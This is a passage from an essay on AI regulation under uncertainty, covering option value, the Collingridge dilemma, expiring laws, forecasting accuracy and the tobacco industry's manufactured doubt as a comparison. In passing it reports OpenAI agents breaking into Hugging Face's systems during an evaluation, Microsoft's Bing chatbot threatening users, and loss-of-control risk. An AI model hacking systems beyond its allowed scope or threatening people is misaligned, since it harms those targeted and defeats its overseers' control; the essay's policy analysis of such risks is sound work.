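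The most important reply is that an unreliable estimate of danger is no evidence of safety. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the fallacy as concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called the future of AI radically uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this mistake in its simple form, because they don't say that AI is safe. But they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. To support the claim, they need an argument about how restrictions work, which they supplied the following year.

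### Deciding without a single probability

A government can use unreliable probabilities without trusting any single one, by taking all those that informed people find plausible and working out how each measure would do at every one of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that estimates of some AI catastrophe run from 0.1 to 10 percent, and that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A reporting duty costs $0.1 billion and removes a twentieth of the risk, while a licensing scheme costs $100 billion and removes half. The reporting duty then has an expected net benefit of $0.4 billion at the lowest probability and $49.9 billion at the highest. The licensing scheme has an expected net loss of $95 billion at the lowest probability and an expected net benefit of $400 billion at the highest.

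| Chance of catastrophe | Reporting duty | Licensing scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$0.4 billion | −$95 billion |
| 1% | +$4.9 billion | −$50 billion |
| 10% | +$49.9 billion | +$400 billion |

The reporting duty is better than doing nothing at every probability in the set, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 can all support it. Licensing is better than doing nothing only if the chance is above 2 percent, so the disagreement matters there. The table assumes that both measures reduce the risk. If licensing made a catastrophe more likely, it would be a mistake at any probability. Testing policies against many futures extends the same method to uncertainties other than the probability.

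When the ranking changes within the set, a government needs another rule. Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. Here that is licensing, because at 10 percent it leaves the smallest expected loss. Maximin doesn't require picking a probability, but taken literally it would justify nearly any expense against any imaginable catastrophe. Tokson limits it to catastrophic risks that are "nontrivial", which still requires a rough judgment of probability. He supports that judgment with a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that in surveys by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40 percent of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10 percent.

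### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor also call for policies that work across a range of estimates. In their view, compromise between the two camps often fails because protecting against one danger can worsen another. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate economic and political power. Spreading AI widely would reduce that concentration but might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

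Their main proposal is resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. For biological weapons, this means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, whether or not an attacker uses AI. For cyberattacks, it means helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their weaknesses before attackers do. They also want governments to fund research on risks and monitor how people use AI, so that future decisions rest on better evidence.

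Narayanan and Kapoor sort these measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret", meaning they help whatever happens with AI. Examples include protecting the free press, building expertise in government, and creating early warning systems. The fourth group, which includes encouraging open model releases and dividing oversight among several regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend this group anyway and want governments to be ready to change course. This fits badly with their rule that policies should do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong, since a government can't recall a model that anyone has been free to download.

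Kapoor and Narayanan reject nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, including through licences and bans on open models. They argue that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, because the techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. If there were fewer models, more products would also depend on each one and share its weaknesses. Their 2026 essay adds that openly available models are only months behind the leading ones, so restrictions would cause little delay. Someone who fears a sudden catastrophe could answer that a few months are valuable if defenders use them. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, and say that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

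This is a large programme of government work, and most of it has not been done. The 2026 essay criticises the US federal government for taking no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, which both camps support. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on the number of agencies and legislators who have to cooperate. This inaction is a serious problem for their position, because a government can reject restrictions in the name of resilience and then fail to build the resilience. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and says it "must become central".

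Kapoor and Narayanan have also become more worried about some risks. After AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation, the two admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still can't say whether AI will give attackers a lasting advantage over defenders, but they think the evidence that it might is already strong enough to warrant urgent action.

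## When waiting for better information pays

The case for waiting also depends on two claims: that better information will come in time for governments to use it, and that acting now costs more than acting later or is harder to undo. Economists have studied both claims since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about land and pollution. Their work can be used to calculate how good the later information has to be to justify waiting.

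### Option value

The option value of waiting is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about natural land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let farmers clear a forest. The farmland would be worth 100. The forest is worth either 200 or 20, with even odds, depending on whether it contains a valuable plant. If the government has to decide now, it compares 100 with the forest's average value of 110 and keeps the forest. If it can wait until it knows, it will keep a forest worth 200 but replace one worth 20 with farmland worth 100, for an average of 150. The option value is the difference, 40.

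Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

Option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

K and D are the later benefits of keeping and developing the land, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The government chooses after learning in the first term and before learning in the second. The difference is never negative because of Jensen's inequality, which also explains why uncertain warming does more damage on average.

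Fisher points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision-maker doesn't learn by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, makes a similar point: delay is pointless if nobody can resolve the ignorance. There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. According to the OECD, a study of Costa Rican forests found that it justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the compensation respondents implicitly wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement.

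### Rinehart's case for delaying AI bills

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute uses option value to argue against passing AI laws early. He is responding to the common worry that technology moves faster than law. In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. Rinehart thinks regulators hold something similar. If they write a rule now, they lose some of their freedom to write a better one once they can see where the problems are, and he wants them to count that loss among the rule's downsides.

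Fisher showed that, in simple models, this kind of option value is mathematically the same as the value of not clearing the forest. But Arrow and Fisher treated development as the irreversible step, so their theory favoured holding developers back, whereas Rinehart treats the law as the step that is hard to reverse. Someone who thinks building a dangerous AI system would be irreversible could use the same theory to argue for delaying the system rather than the law.

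Rinehart also argues that waiting leaves people less exposed than it seems. By his count, over 500 federal rules, standards and similar documents already bear on AI, and regulators can also use consumer protection law and order product recalls. He thinks the federal government, rather than the states, should handle speculative risks, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". His case depends on someone detecting the danger early enough to respond, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

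### How reliable the warning has to be

Suppose a safeguard costs 10, whether a government adopts it now or later, and prevents a harm that would cost 100. There is a 20 percent chance that AI is harmful in this way. Acting now costs 10 and never acting costs 20 on average, so if those were the only choices, the government should act now.

But it can also wait for a warning. Let q be the chance that, if AI is harmful, a clear warning comes in time for the government to finish its preparations. If the safeguard takes four years to prepare, a warning three years ahead doesn't count. When AI turns out to be harmless, waiting costs nothing. When it is harmful, waiting costs 10 if the warning comes in time and 100 if it doesn't. The average cost of waiting is:

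0.2 × (10q + 100(1 − q)) = 0.2 × (100 − 90q) = 20 − 18q

Waiting has a lower expected cost than acting now, which costs 10, only if the probability of a warning, q, is above about 0.56. If the warning is certain to come, waiting costs 2, so the option value is 8. If the chance of a warning is 50%, waiting has an expected cost of 11 and the government should act now.

With a probability of harm p, a harm H, a cost C of acting now and a cost L of acting late, waiting is better when:

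q > (H − C/p) / (H − L)

The table gives the value that q has to exceed if the harm is 100 and acting now costs 10.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Acting late costs 10 | Acting late costs 30 | Acting late costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.71 | Waiting is never better |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.95 | Waiting is never better |
| 50% | 0.89 | Waiting is never better | Waiting is never better |

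At a 10 percent chance of harm, the safeguard costs as much as the average harm it prevents, so even a small chance of a warning makes waiting better than acting now. At 50 percent, waiting makes sense only if the warning is very reliable and acting late still costs little.

How much it matters that acting now costs more than acting later depends on which of the two costs changes. If experience halves the cost of the later safeguard, from 10 to 5, the required q falls only from 0.56 to 0.53. If instead an early rule is clumsy and costs 15 rather than 10, the required q falls to 0.28. The early cost has a larger effect because a government that acts now bears it whatever happens, while one that waits bears the late cost only if AI is harmful and the warning comes. A defender of waiting should therefore focus on showing that early laws are wasteful, rather than that later ones will be cheap.

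Rinehart's conclusion may also depend more on his point about existing law than on option value. If existing law would halve the damage, from 100 to 50, waiting is better in this example for any q above zero. A reduction that large could be realistic for fraud or faulty products, which courts and regulators already deal with, but a product recall seems unlikely to halve the damage from a system that people can no longer control.

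The example also assumes no false alarms. If a harmless AI has a one in four chance of setting off a warning that the government acts on, waiting becomes less attractive and is the better choice only if q exceeds 0.67.

### Why acting late may cost more

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time they do know, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that control has by then become "costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it couldn't have foreseen the air pollution.

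Under the dilemma in the worked example, a longer wait raises both the chance of a warning and the loss from acting on it. Waiting longer can therefore be worse even though the government learns more. At a 20 percent chance of harm, a government that would get a warning 60 percent of the time should wait if the loss from acting late is 10, but not if it is 30.

As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge's solution was to make decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than to predict better. He called the cost of correcting a mistake the "control cost". Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs. He also listed features that make a technology hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The data centres that companies build to train AI have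 all of these features.

Governments have since done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone made them cut emissions, but regulators did catch up. They could often do so because the pollutants were familiar, even though the technology was new. The risks of nuclear power were harder to calculate, but they came from a small number of sites run by competent organisations, which could build in several layers of safety.

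According to the article, slow regulation succeeds only where nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. It describes control as hardest when the cause of harm is newly discovered, when the harm depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI seems to fit all three descriptions. As with nuclear power, inspectors could visit the few companies that train the most capable models, but inspections help less once similar models are free to download.

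### Harm that lasts and law that lasts

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. Repealing a pollution rule won't recover the money a power company spent on scrubbers to comply with it, and sunk costs like this are a reason to learn more before acting. But pollution can also do permanent damage, which is a reason not to wait. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies the same tension in climate policy.

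With AI, the lasting harm might be the theft of a dangerous model, which nobody can undo, or at worst human extinction. Regulation can also do lasting harm, partly for political reasons. A bad law can survive for years after most people know it is bad. A new licensing agency, for example, has staff and a budget to defend, and companies that already have licences may like a rule that keeps competitors out.

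Pindyck's mathematics favours waiting. In his main model, the damage done by each unit of pollution rises and falls at random, and a government can pay a sunk cost at any time to end emissions for good. An ordinary cost-benefit test tells it to act as soon as the expected damage it would avoid is as large as the cost. Pindyck finds that it should instead wait until the damage is γ/(γ − 1) times as large, where γ is the positive solution of:

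½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − r = 0

Here σ is the volatility of the damage, α is its expected growth rate and r is the discount rate. If the damage has no expected growth, the discount rate is 4 percent a year and volatility is 20 percent, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the expected damage is twice the cost. If volatility is 10 percent, it should wait until the expected damage is about 1.4 times the cost.

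But this depends on the model's assumptions about costs and delay. In the model, all the costs of the policy are sunk, while a short delay adds only a short period of emissions. Pindyck acknowledges that the assumption about costs may be extreme. The assumption about delay may also be wrong for a sudden AI catastrophe, because all the harm could happen during one month without a safeguard. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model by Kolstad, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start if the policy has no sunk cost. If the cost is at least partly sunk, uncertainty can push the decision either way.

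### Laws that expire

A government can reduce the downside of acting early by committing itself to less. An expiry date ends a law unless legislators vote to renew it. A review clause requires them to reconsider the law by a certain date but leaves it in force. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a short online post, argues that reversibility is a matter of degree and depends partly on whether an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it and whether they could deliberately undo it. A law with an expiry date lapses by default, so its opponents don't have to win a vote to repeal it.

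In the worked example, suppose that 4 of the safeguard's cost of 10 falls in the first five years and the other 6 comes later, and that after five years everyone knows whether AI is harmful. That might be too late for a government that waited, but a law already in force would have been preventing the harm in the meantime. A law that expires after five years costs 4, plus a 20 percent chance of another 6, or 5.2 on average. Waiting is better than this law only if q is above 0.82, compared with 0.56 for a permanent law.

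If nobody knows the answer after five years, legislators can renew the law, and the total cost is 10 again. But if they fail to agree, the law lapses and the country is left unprotected after it has already spent 4. A review clause avoids this, but it makes a bad law easier to keep. On the whole, the theory supports temporary measures. Pindyck reports that Kolstad found temporary emission cuts better than permanent ones in a model where society learns over time.

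When a law expires, companies don't recover what they spent on complying with it. An expiry date also adds legal uncertainty, which, as Rinehart says, is expensive for companies and is why they want clear rules. A law that may disappear in five years makes it harder for them to plan. This matters most for rules that require large investments and much less for a duty to report incidents, which a company can stop performing the day the law ends.

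### Whether information on AI arrives in time

So far q has been an invented number. Nobody can measure it for AI, but the accuracy of past forecasts gives some idea of how much notice governments might get. In Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

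Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters, but he still greatly underestimated it in some cases. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, on METR's measure, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April of that year.

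Forecasts that predict a capability too late reduce the chance of a timely warning. Suppose a ministry had started work in 2026 on a safeguard that would take four years to build, expecting AI to master FrontierMath in 2030. By September 2026, it would still have had more than three years of work left, with almost no time before AI reached that level.

Other reviews have found forecasts more accurate. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results and found most of them fairly close. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60 percent and AI scored about 73. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is only one benchmark, but hacking is the ability on the list that a government would most want to be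 warned about. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey of 352 AI scientists and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. So experts don't always underestimate AI progress, though many have recently.

Governments can also respond to what AI has already done instead of relying on forecasts. This is the best argument for waiting, and experience since 2023 gives it a good deal of support. In early 2023, METR's time-horizon measure didn't exist, and few people had seen an AI agent do useful work. A law written then might have judged how dangerous a model was by the computing power used to train it. That law would have missed two of the four drivers of recent progress that Todd lists, because letting a model compute for longer before it answers and giving it software tools to act with both take effect after training.

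Measurements have also changed people's minds quickly. By the end of 2025 Todd had realised that he was giving too much weight to the slower trend from before 2024, and his forecasts improved. The Hugging Face break-in changed Kapoor and Narayanan's minds about AI's progress at hacking. Defenders of waiting hope for warnings like this one, which was clear enough to persuade sceptics and came before any catastrophe.

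Warnings like this are most likely for harms that build up gradually. Fraud, for example, has victims from the beginning, and a government that waits for the first thousand cases can still prevent the next million. Waiting allows some harm, but the government will know much better what to prohibit.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that several of the most fundamental disagreements about AI and its safety will remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, without claiming precision, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He wants a pause in AI development now.

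Irving's claim about the disagreements is a judgment, though it comes from someone whose job was to study these risks for a government. It also fits the evidence governments have been getting. A test can show that a model is able to break into a computer, but it is much harder to show that people would keep control of a system far more capable than any they have tested. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) say that better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed. Governments may therefore have learned a lot since 2023 about what AI can do but still know little about the question that worries Irving most.

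If he is right, waiting has no option value on that question, because we won't learn anything in time. That doesn't show that a pause is worth its cost. Without learning, the choice is between acting now and never acting, and it depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who accepts Irving's 50 percent should be willing to pay up to half the cost of the catastrophe for a measure certain to prevent it, while the limit for someone who accepts the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent is less than a hundredth of that. The smaller sum is still enormous if the catastrophe is extinction, but the difference matters for a measure as expensive and uncertain as a pause.

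The chance of a timely warning also depends partly on what governments do while they wait. A government that delays limits on what companies may build, but requires them to test their models and report incidents, is more likely to learn of a danger early. If it delays the testing and reporting requirements too, it has less reason to expect to learn anything by waiting.

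## Doubt as a tactic: the tobacco companies

A government that waits for better evidence about a product often has to get much of it from the companies that sell the product, and those companies may profit from the delay. Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party exaggerates or creates to delay regulation. The best-documented case is the American cigarette industry, because leaks and lawsuits made public what its executives and scientists wrote to each other.

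### The first studies and the "Frank Statement"

In 1950 researchers in the United States and Britain published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Comparisons like this can mislead, for instance if patients misremember how much they smoked, so there were honest reasons to want more research.

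In 1953, as public concern about smoking grew, the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response and jointly hired a public relations firm. According to the appeals court ruling in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009), they agreed from the start that none would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than a rival's. In a planning memo, the firm ruled out any claim that a filter or a longer cigarette made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what".

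On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. For more than forty years they maintained that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer, that cigarettes were not harmful to health, and that the question needed more research. They also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund studies. Time's *The Controversial Princess* put the cost at $3.7 million and reported that many people regarded the committee as a smokescreen.

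Part of the 1954 position was defensible. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who later tried the companies for fraud, accepted that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964. But Kessler (2006) found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* that the companies acknowledged the link in internal documents from those years while denying it in public. About two thirds of American men smoked regularly in 1955, and the companies were giving them a reason not to quit.

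### The Surgeon General's report and the 1965 hearings

By 1960 medical organisations in several countries had called smoking an important health hazard. The Public Health Service (1964) acknowledged in the foreword to its report that few medical questions had created more scientific debate, but it thought it necessary to establish the direction of the evidence as precisely as possible and act on it. Surgeon General Luther Terry released the report on 11 January to more than 200 reporters, according to CSTS's *Blowing Smoke*. Kessler treated the report as the point when scientists reached a consensus that smoking causes disease.

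Life (1964) described evidence from several kinds of research. Researchers had given mice skin cancer by painting them with tar from cigarette smoke. Autopsies showed much greater damage in the lungs of heavy smokers. In one large study, farmers who smoked died at a rate of 1,451 per 100,000, compared with 716 for farmers who didn't. Because both groups were farmers, it is hard to blame city air for the difference. But Life noted that nobody had yet worked out exactly how any substance causes any kind of cancer.

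The tobacco companies had time to prepare for the report. In July 1963, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, one of the largest companies, wrote an internal memo about it, reproduced in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. After the report appeared, the companies kept saying that the question was open.

In 1965 Congress held hearings on smoking. One cancer doctor testified that Congress should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", a remark quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission had already planned to require health warnings on both packs and advertisements. Congress instead ordered a mild warning on packs, that smoking "may be hazardous", and barred regulators from requiring any warning in advertisements until mid-1969.

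### "Doubt is our product"

In 1969 someone at Brown & Williamson proposed using the company's advertisements to "counter the anti-cigarette forces". The document, which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes, contains the well-known line "Doubt is our product". The author wrote that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a means of establishing a controversy.

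The sentence is less of a confession than people often assume, because its author also wrote that a controversy would give the company a chance to put across "the real facts" about smoking. The document shows that the company was considering doubt as a marketing method, but it doesn't show on its own that the author thought cigarettes were deadly. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the method more exactly in a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch. He called it a "holding strategy" of creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

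Other papers show what the executives knew. In 1971 the president of Philip Morris, Joseph Cullman, said on television that cigarettes posed no hazard to pregnant women or their babies. His head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. In 1977 a company lawyer warned Cullman that a project the industry had helped fund had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. William Farone, a scientist who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he never met a colleague there who said smoking didn't cause disease.

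The companies did the same with addiction. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), a study of leaked papers, found that employees of Brown & Williamson and its British sister company had researched nicotine's effects from 1962 to 1984. In public, a Tobacco Institute vice-president compared smokers to chocoholics.

When a 1981 study linked lung cancer to other people's smoke, the Tobacco Institute ran advertisements saying the study contained a statistical error. According to the D.C. Circuit, the industry's own consultants said the institute knew at the time that the study was correct and contained no such error.

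### How the method worked

The companies asked for a kind of proof that no study could give. Nobody could order thousands of people to smoke for thirty years and forbid thousands of others to, and nobody understood the mechanism of any cancer. A general counsel of Philip Morris could therefore declare that no one had found an ingredient in smoke "that causes human disease". If governments had applied this scientific-sounding standard generally, they could have regulated almost nothing that causes cancer. Governments did have good evidence of another kind, from death rates, autopsies and animals, and all of it indicated that smoking causes cancer.

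Paying for research made the companies' demand for more of it look sincere. The industry's research council also ran "special projects" to produce favourable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) describes how lawyers helped to direct some of this work. Later the companies created a centre for research on indoor air so that their studies of second-hand smoke would look independent. Even accurate research can help a company that says only more research can settle a question, because each new grant makes the question look unsettled.

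Finally, the companies kept describing the question as open, whatever the answer was. Scientists at R.J. Reynolds, another of the companies, wrote that the presence of cancer-causing compounds in cigarettes was well established. Twenty-eight years later, Reynolds was still telling newspaper readers that the link between smoking and disease was "an open controversy".

### The judgment of 2006

The Justice Department sued the companies in 1999 under a federal racketeering law, which required it to prove deliberate fraud. After a nine-month trial, Kessler ruled in August 2006 that they had knowingly deceived the public about disease, addiction, low-tar cigarettes and second-hand smoke, among other things. In a passage reprinted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, she wrote that they had sold a lethal product "with zeal, with deception". She also found that the government had failed to prove some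 of its allegations, such as that the companies deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market.

Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling, but the appeals court upheld most of it. The penalties were light because an earlier appeal had barred the government from taking the companies' past profits, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the result largely a moral victory. Kessler did order the companies to publish corrections. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*, they had until June 2018 to put the corrections on their websites, and displays in shops began only in July 2023, almost seventeen years after the judgment.

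It is hard to say how much the campaign delayed tobacco regulation. Millions of people enjoyed smoking, and such a large industry would have had allies in Congress even if it had been honest.

### Telling tactical doubt from honest doubt

S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, wrote that demanding scientific proof is always a formula for delay and "usually the first reaction of the guilty". But innocent people ask for proof too. The tobacco case suggests four better questions to ask about someone who appeals to uncertainty:

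1. Does this person privately know or believe something that contradicts the public statement?
2. Do they refuse to say what evidence would be enough?
3. Do they oppose efforts to gather that evidence?
4. Have they hidden an interest in the outcome?

The strongest sign of bad faith is that a company privately knows its statements are false, and this was decisive in court. The companies argued that their statements on second-hand smoke were honest opinions, since scientists had reached no consensus on it until 1986. The judges said it didn't matter what other people knew, because a company commits fraud if it says something it knows to be false. They also asked whether the particular executives who made or approved a statement knew it was false, and doubted that a court could establish intent by adding up what different employees knew. So when a company's staff disagree about a risk, the beliefs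 of some of them may not be enough to prove fraud.

This sign usually comes to light too late. The 1953 meeting led to a judgment 53 years later. Executives have also learned to write less down. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report possible dangers by email, because an opposing lawyer may later find the message. So a lack of incriminating memos doesn't show that a company is sincere.

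A government that has to decide sooner must rely mostly on the other questions, whose answers are less conclusive. Honest people often can't say in advance exactly what would change their minds. It is more suspicious when someone names a standard and then asks for more after researchers meet it. Someone may oppose a reporting rule because it is badly drafted or expensive. But if they say the evidence is too thin and then resist every way of getting more, they probably don't want more evidence. The tobacco companies suppressed their own research. The Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records a $2.75 million penalty against Philip Morris after eleven of its executives and officers violated an order to preserve documents.

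A hidden interest is the weakest evidence of whether a claim is true. As the appeals court noted, companies often conceal their support for favourable research without meaning to defraud anyone. Disclosure still helps readers see which claims to check more carefully.

### The same questions in the AI debate

AI researchers Casper and colleagues see similar rhetoric in arguments about AI. They print three quotations with the subject blanked out and ask readers to guess which debate each comes from. One is the 1965 testimony. In another, from 1990, Fred Singer calls the scientific case on climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time", an argument that also suited fossil-fuel companies. The third is from a 2024 letter by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposing SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI. The members conceded that the risks might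 justify the bill's precautions, but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

The quotations sound alike, but blanking out the subject also removes the evidence needed to judge whether a call for caution is reasonable. By 1965 researchers had counted the deaths of smokers and non-smokers, while nobody in 2024 had anything comparable for catastrophes caused by AI. The AI quotation also comes from legislators rather than a company. The comparison is a good reason to look closely at such arguments, but it can't show that the people making them are insincere. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against jumping to conclusions from quotes taken out of context.

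They make a more specific complaint about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen academics. The article argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make heavy policy commitments. Five of its authors had business ties that it didn't mention. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they didn't name the affiliations.

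A new version, published in the journal *Science* in July 2025, lists many of its authors' ties. The list covers three of the five people in the complaint, but not the other two, whose positions may have changed by then. It also includes ties that Casper and colleagues hadn't raised, such as one author's part-time job at Meta and another's consulting work for Nvidia.

The complaint about disclosure was fair, but the rest of the evidence doesn't suggest a delaying tactic. Casper and colleagues don't claim that any of the authors privately believed something different. They call the article's milestones for future research "unworkably vague" and say that existing work arguably meets them, which is a weakness if governments are supposed to wait for them. But the article also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, although it gave regulators no particular role in them. The 2025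 version asked governments to require more disclosure from AI companies and to protect outside researchers. It also cited the tobacco industry as an example of how people can misuse calls for evidence.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which involved some of the same people, went further. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five, co-led the project. The report counts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence for policy, along with harms already observed. Someone trying to delay regulation until a disaster happened would be unlikely to take that position.

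Disclosure is easier to assess for Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, because his employer is well known to invest in AI companies. He wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of other computer systems. He at least specifies the kind of evidence he wants, but for anyone to meet his standard, he would also need to say how much added risk would justify new rules.

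A company that holds the evidence itself is harder to judge. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and two years later Microsoft had not published a report on what went wrong. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment raise the same problem. Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, including security. But a company that keeps such evidence to itself shouldn't be able to cite the lack of public evidence as a reason to leave it alone.

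### Where the parallel fails

The largest difference is that researchers had already measured the harm from tobacco. Some harms from AI also have victims, including fraud and fake sexual images of real people, and doubt about those can resemble the tobacco companies' doubt quite closely. But the risks behind the most demanding proposals, such as people losing control of advanced AI, are still mostly forecasts, so anyone who says they are unproven is right, whatever their motives.

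This makes it harder to call the demand for proof dishonest, but the demand can cause just as much delay. Nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe before it happens, so a government that insists on evidence of harm that has already happened will always act too late to prevent the first catastrophe. Officials therefore need to ask whether anyone could meet the proposed standard in time, even if the person proposing it is sincere.

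AI developers have also warned of the dangers themselves, and some of their executives have publicly called for a slowdown. The cigarette companies, by contrast, agreed in 1953 not even to hint that one brand might be safer than another. An AI company that wanted to manufacture doubt would have little chance of persuading people that nobody had ever thought AI dangerous. It could more plausibly mislead them about details, such as how well a particular safeguard works or what an unreleased model can do.

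People can also have an interest in encouraging alarm. A company may hope that talk of enormously powerful AI will attract investors, or that strict rules will burden its smaller rivals. Researchers who study catastrophic risks may find it easier to raise money when people are frightened. The four questions apply to these companies and researchers too, including whether they can say what evidence would make them less worried.

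An argument can be sound even if the person making it has something to gain. While American companies were denying any link between smoking and cancer, the British cigarette maker Rothmans announced that the link was "established beyond all reasonable doubt". Time's *The Filter War* reported that Rothmans was trying to sell Canadians its own filter brand, which it claimed yielded 14 to 39 percent less tar than the leading competitors. Rothmans was right about cancer, but American courts later found that filtered and low-tar cigarettes gave smokers no meaningful reduction in risk, partly because people inhaled more deeply to get the same nicotine.

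## Waiting for a narrower estimate in climate policy

A government can accept that a harm is real and still want a better estimate of its size before paying to prevent it. This position is more reasonable than the tobacco companies' because it doesn't require denying the evidence. In climate policy, the estimate is of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Scientists estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and the official range was just as wide in 2013.

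### Where the range comes from

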